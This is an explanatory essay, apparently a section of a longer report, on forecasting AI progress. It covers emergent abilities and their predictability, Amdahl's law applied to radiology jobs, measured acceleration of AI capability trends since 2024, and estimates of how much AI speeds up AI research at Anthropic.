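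All-or-nothing marking is also often the right choice, because someone who needs a sum has no use for an answer with only four of its five digits correct. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows gradual progress. The label matters little to a forecaster. If the finer measure rises smoothly, she can use it to predict when the ability will become useful, but the change will still seem sudden to users.

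### Real jumps, and whether anyone can predict them

Later experiments found jumps that a change of marking can't remove. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; a different Zhao) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting points. The models were trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results split into two groups, with one group of models having learned a general method, the other not, and few falling in between. The split remained when the team replaced all-or-nothing marking with a continuous measure of error.

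As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Suppose the chance of learning a skill rises in equal steps over five successive sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A company that trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by three successes, and wrongly conclude that the third size is a threshold.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness during training. They trained a small language model in five sizes, ten times each. All the models in the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The models that succeeded did so abruptly, when parts of the network learned to pick out the relevant earlier words. Copying these attention patterns into a version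 of the model saved just before the jump gave that version most of the ability. The task needed two patterns working together, one to find the previous word and one to copy.

Reinforcement learning can produce jumps for a related reason. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. At 95%, it succeeds about once in 170. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which practice on shorter tasks keeps improving the underlying skills while the score on longer tasks stays near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that scores went through a long plateau and then rose suddenly in two families of models, on tasks that included simulating bouncing balls.

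Predicting results on particular tasks is still difficult. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped, fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that better measures remove some but not all of the irregularity.

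Two recent methods are meant to detect progress before a model's score improves. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, show a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each word. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step. They used this measure to predict accuracy after up to 18 times as much training compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

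*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) followed 30 small models with identical settings and looked for an internal mechanism that forms before a certain ability appears. The order in which the models formed the mechanism almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability, and the mechanism typically formed about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared. The method works only if researchers already know what to look for, and nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that forecasters care about.

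### The part that AI can't speed up

A weak part can also hold back a job even when AI does everything else extremely well. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, described this limit in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI can do nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes at least an hour however fast AI becomes, so AI can make it at most ten times as fast.

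| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Once AI is very fast, extending it to the remaining work speeds up a job far more than making it faster still. Halving the part that AI can't do doubles the maximum speed-up, just as halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain of steps that AI can complete at a given success rate. A job can therefore change little through years of progress and then change quickly when AI takes over the last few tasks.

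Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but people may do more of a step once it becomes faster, or drop a slow step altogether. The law also describes only how quickly a fixed amount of work gets done, so it can't predict how many people an employer will want.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists failed for these reasons. He told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). The ten-year deadline ran out in November 2026, according to the forum discussion *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*

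Eight years after the forecast, an article in The New Republic described the largest shortage of radiologists in history, with patients at some centres waiting months for scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025 and that demand for them was growing fast. One American health system uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology and cardiology. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* relays the New York Times's judgement that these models have made staff more efficient without eliminating anyone's job.

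Hinton was more accurate about what AI would be able to do. Gommers and colleagues published a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence that AI helps radiologists read mammograms, but the trial didn't test AI working alone.

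Even an AI system that is better than a skilled radiologist on average will make some mistakes a person wouldn't, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Smithsonian Magazine. Someone then has to find the rare errors among many correct answers. Suppose 5 in 1,000 patients have a disease, and an AI system detects 90% of those cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients. For every 1,000 patients, it will flag about 54, of whom only four or five are ill. If a radiologist has to check every flag, that limits how much time AI can save.

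Hinton has explained his mistake in two ways. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. In June 2026 he said, as described earlier, that he had judged the job by one former student and overlooked how demand for scans would grow.

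The 2026 explanation is better because neither of its reasons depends on how well AI reads scans. The first reason was an error about radiologists' work, which also includes talking to patients and carrying out image-guided procedures. The second was an error about demand.

Suppose radiologists spend 60% of their time reading scans, and AI takes over all of that work. By Amdahl's law, each radiologist can then handle 2.5 times as many patients.

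| Change in the number of patients scanned | Radiologists needed, compared with before |
|---|---|
| No change | 40% |
| 1.5 times as many | 60% |
| 2.5 times as many | 100% |
| 3 times as many | 120% |

The same perfect AI reader could therefore lead to mass redundancies or a hiring boom. Anyone who uses an AI capability to forecast employment also has to forecast how much of the job that capability covers, how much more of the service people will want, and how quickly hospitals and regulators will accept the technology.

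The economist Joshua Gans, who had studied what radiologists do, heard the 2016 talk. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, he found Hinton's prediction compelling but didn't think the advice followed from it. The advice was also riskier than the prediction, because American radiologists train for ten or eleven years after college. Students who entered medical school in 2016 are only now starting to qualify. If medical schools had listened to Hinton, the shortage would be worse and would take about a decade to fix.

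## Why progress sped up after 2024

After 2024, AI began to improve faster even on scales that smooth out most of the jumps caused by thresholds and all-or-nothing marking. Those scoring methods can make steady progress look sudden, but they can't fully explain the speedup.

### Measuring the speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for a change of pace: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a machine-learning test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. These were a single straight line, a pair of separate lines (one for reasoning models and one for all other models), a line with a possible bend, and five curves that steepen in different ways, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

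A flexible curve can match past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI scored each curve on results later than the data used to fit it. For the capabilities index, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in their predictions for the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the test.

On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures. The test is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it can't show whether progress settled at a new steady pace or was still speeding up.

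| Measure | Slower pace | Faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index, before and after April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year |
| Capabilities index, other models and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |
| METR's 50% time horizon, estimates from early 2025 and November 2026 | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.6 months |

Epoch AI first divided the models by date and found that the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. It later divided them by type, using scores it collected in September 2026. METR gave the newer doubling time in its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A time horizon that doubles every seven months becomes 3.3 times as long in a year, compared with ten times as long if it doubles every 3.6 months.

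WeirdML's rules may explain why it didn't show the speed-up. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI notes that developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on conditions like these. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

Progress on WeirdML was fast, even though it didn't accelerate. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into time horizons, which grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. They doubled roughly every five months throughout, faster than the seven months METR found. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, had more than three times the time horizon of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier. But from o1-preview to Opus 4.6, the doubling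 time was about six and a half months. On this test, reasoning seems to have produced a single jump and no lasting increase in pace, though the margins of error are wide.

### A new method with its own curve

Gains from a training method often follow an S-shaped curve. They are small at first, because developers are still learning to use the method and spend little on it. Then they come quickly, and later they shrink as the easy improvements run out. If a new method starts producing rapid gains as an old one's gains shrink, total progress can continue or even speed up. The figures below are invented.

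| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the old method | 10 | 20 | 27 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Points from the new method | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 28 | 38 | 51 | 61 |
| Gain over the year before | | 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 10 |

In year 3, the yearly gain falls from 10 points to 8, and the new method has contributed only one point. Someone who studied only the old method would correctly see that it was running out and would predict a final total of about 31, but the total reaches 61 by year 6. A forecast that assumed year 5's gain of 13 points would continue every year would soon be too high, unless another method came along.

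In this picture, pretraining is the old method and reinforcement learning is the new one. Late 2024 resembles year 3, because people were reporting that progress from pretraining had stalled just as the first reasoning models came out. Epoch AI cautions that it can't isolate one cause of the speedup, because within a few months developers used more reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and trained them to write out their working.

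The three measures that sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best because answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, and Naam's comparison of benchmark trends with real research tasks at OpenAI suggests the same.

The timing is a problem for the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's first analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

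Part of the gap may come from the method, because fitting one continuous line with a bend to data that contain a jump puts the bend too early. Epoch AI's two fitted lines show a jump in September 2024, when the first reasoning models scored almost 5 points above the older trend, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. If the newer line is extended backwards, it crosses the older one around February 2024, seven months before the jump.

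But models without reasoning also seem to have sped up in 2024. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, then by 10 points in the next 11 months. The estimates for the earliest models are uncertain by several points, so the slow first year may not be real. If it is, reasoning explains much of the acceleration but not all of it.

### Why averaging the trends gave slow forecasts

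In early 2025, forecasters could choose between two doubling times for AI time horizons. METR's long-run figure was seven months, but METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. The midpoint, 5.5 months, sounds prudent. The table projects 20 months ahead from a time horizon of one hour, which was about the best in March 2025.

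| Doubling time | Doublings by November 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 5.5 months | 3.6 | 12 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 32 hours |

In November 2026, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The averaged forecast is less than half of that, but the four-month trend comes much closer.

Averaging two figures makes sense when they are noisy measurements of the same thing, but these reflected rival explanations of what had happened. If the pace had changed in 2024, data from 2019 to 2023 were a poor guide to the new pace. If it hadn't, the four-month figure was a fluke and seven months was right. Either way, 5.5 months was an unlikely answer. A forecaster who couldn't decide between the explanations should have put some probability near 7 hours and some near 32, rather than confidently predicting 12.

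The speedup was harder to see at the time, because METR had only about a year of data at the faster pace. The long-run doubling time also changed very little as more evidence came in, because a trend line through six or seven years of data can hide a change in the last two. When METR recalculated the trend in January 2026, using its old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time was still 196 days, or about seven months.

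The same kind of compromise was still producing cautious forecasts in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one such forecast for the end of the year. The longest time horizon then was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by December, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case progress had recently sped up. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, that was already more than half of the increase forecast by December.

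The essay's forecast may have been more accurate than the essay concludes. It gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40, and METR's November figure of 27 hours lies between them. A comparison on the original tasks might show the forecast to be less accurate.

### The argument that the boost is temporary

Some forecasters accepted that AI had sped up but expected the faster pace to end. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argued that AI companies were expanding methods that are expensive to scale, starting from a very low base. That growth has to slow once the methods take up a large share of a company's compute.

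Suppose a company's total compute grows fivefold a year, and the share it uses for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Over those two years, total compute grows 25-fold and the share grows 50-fold, so compute for reinforcement learning grows 1,250-fold, or about 35-fold a year. If the share then stays at 50%, this compute grows only fivefold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of this compute, progress slows by 55%, and a doubling time of 3.6 months lengthens to eight months.

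People who made this argument in early 2026 expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons again growing at roughly their old pace. The public data don't show a slowdown so far. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14.8 points a year from September 2024 to August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then until June 2026.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new high of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model had beaten it by 13 August, when Epoch AI's table ends. By then the trend line was 2 points above that high. The gap is within Epoch AI's 90% range, and the index also went 15 weeks without a new high in early 2025, with no lasting slowdown afterward. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November is stronger evidence that the pace held up through 2026. The prediction can still come true in 2027.

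The boost from reinforcement learning may also have faded and been replaced by something else. *Over eight months of progress in two* considers whether an unusually large training run caused the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos model. If it did, Anthropic's later models might return to a slower pace of improvement. The essay's guess is that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly in line with the industry's long-run trend but may be above Anthropic's own. So even if the argument is right about reinforcement learning, it could be wrong about AI progress as a whole.

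### When AI speeds up AI research

The other possible cause of a lasting speed-up is AI itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that produce more capable AI systems, which then find further improvements. Companies could run many copies of an automated researcher at once, day and night. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

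Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on two quantities. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms. A simple growth equation is:

Yearly growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*f* − *d*)

The constant *c* sets the starting pace. The exponent *f* measures feedback. If *A* rises by 1%, researchers (human and AI together) get about *f*% more research done. The exponent *d* measures difficulty. If *A* rises by 1%, the next improvement of the same size takes about *d*% more research. The growth rate of *A* rises if *f* is greater than *d*, stays constant (exponential growth) if they are equal, and falls if *f* is smaller.

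To see why, suppose *A* doubles. Research now goes 2^*f* times as fast, but the next doubling requires 2^*d* times as much of it, so it takes 2^(*d* − *f*) times as long as the last one did. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three go like this:

| Feedback (*f*) | Difficulty (*d*) | Months for four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
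| 1 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

With *f* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, the waiting times never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means *A* would become infinite within that time, like the hyperbola among Epoch AI's eight curves, but in practice some other resource would run out first.

The equation also implies that AI can make research much faster without starting a runaway process. If AI made research twice as fast and then gave no further speedup, the series of doublings would take half as long but follow the same pattern as before. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next improvement.

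The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose that doing 100 times as much research work on the same chips produces only about 6.3 times as many results (100^0.4). This reduces feedback from 1 to 0.4. Difficulty, still at 0.5, now exceeds feedback, so successive doublings take 12, 12.9, 13.8 and 14.8 months. Progress gradually slows instead of exploding, unless the company keeps buying more chips.

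But better researchers could get more out of each experiment. Chan and colleagues cite early work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. Such predictions could save compute by ruling out bad ideas before anyone tests them. Chan and colleagues conclude that compute limits and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen acceleration, but that at least some speed-up seems plausible.

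METR has tested AI systems on research while counting the cost of the experiments. The test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500, with most of the time spent on ideas that failed.

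METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run and estimated the budget below which the model would achieve more than a person with the same money. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. METR started the models from a record that people had already optimised heavily, so easy gains were scarce. Even so, the result suggests that in mid-2026 public models were useful for small improvements but couldn't make large improvements even with a large research budget.

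### Inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much of this work AI does. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The estimate uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Leading, the level just below full autonomy, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

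The company derived the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. It acknowledges that no standard method exists for such estimates and that using AI to assess AI's work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

AI leads 26% of the work, and how much this speeds up research depends on how much time it saves. If that share took no time and nothing else changed, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. To double the overall speed, AI would also have to make the other 74% about one and a half times as fast. That is possible, because AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work.

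Estimates of the actual gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per person | Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times the earlier level |
| A researcher's total output | Second quarter of 2026 | More than twice |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, compared with having no AI | August 2026 | Less than twice |
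| Staff members' own productivity with the best internal model | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores, compared with its earlier pace | Year to October 2026 | 1.9 times |

The estimate of a researcher's output comes from METR researcher Kwa (2026), who put the eightfold increase in code into several standard economic models. In every model, output more than doubled. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful given Anthropic's warning about the eightfold figure. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

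According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The company had become less confident in this estimate because models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests.

The staff's own estimates are the hardest to interpret. Their estimate of a 12-fold gain comes from informal polls and interviews, and is about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Read literally, that claim would mean AI helped Anthropic as much as if every technical employee could think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast, which Redwood Research thought very unlikely. A person can truthfully report producing 12 times as much of something without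 the company progressing 12 times as fast.

For an assessment published on 5 November, METR studied Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's researchers would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) The 95% confidence interval for the speedup in benchmark score growth alone was 1.5 to 2.8 times.

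METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and thought that AI's help probably accounted for most of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI's help accounts for just over half of the increase, the company would still be moving almost one and a half times as fast as before without that help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Popst points out that the earlier acceleration began well over a year before AI models were good enough at coding to help researchers much, so the feedback loop can't explain why AI sped up in 2024, though it may help to explain what has happened since.

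METR also saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months. That is evidence against the compute objection, at least in the short run. But METR said it wasn't confident, and it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as new information came in.

Outsiders can't check most of this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that there was some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the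 company's research, but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. This speedup is close to METR's figure and doesn't depend on Anthropic's data.

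However, the best score from any company rose no faster in that period than before. Anthropic was 3 points behind OpenAI in September 2025 and slightly ahead by June 2026, so about a fifth of its gain came from catching up. Without those 3 points, its pace would have been about 1.4 times its earlier pace. The public record therefore supports a speed-up at Anthropic, but not yet a second acceleration across the industry. The most recent evidence for a second acceleration comes from models Anthropic has not released.

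If METR is right, some well-informed people underestimated the effect. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's range starts at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's, so his forecast could still turn out to be right.
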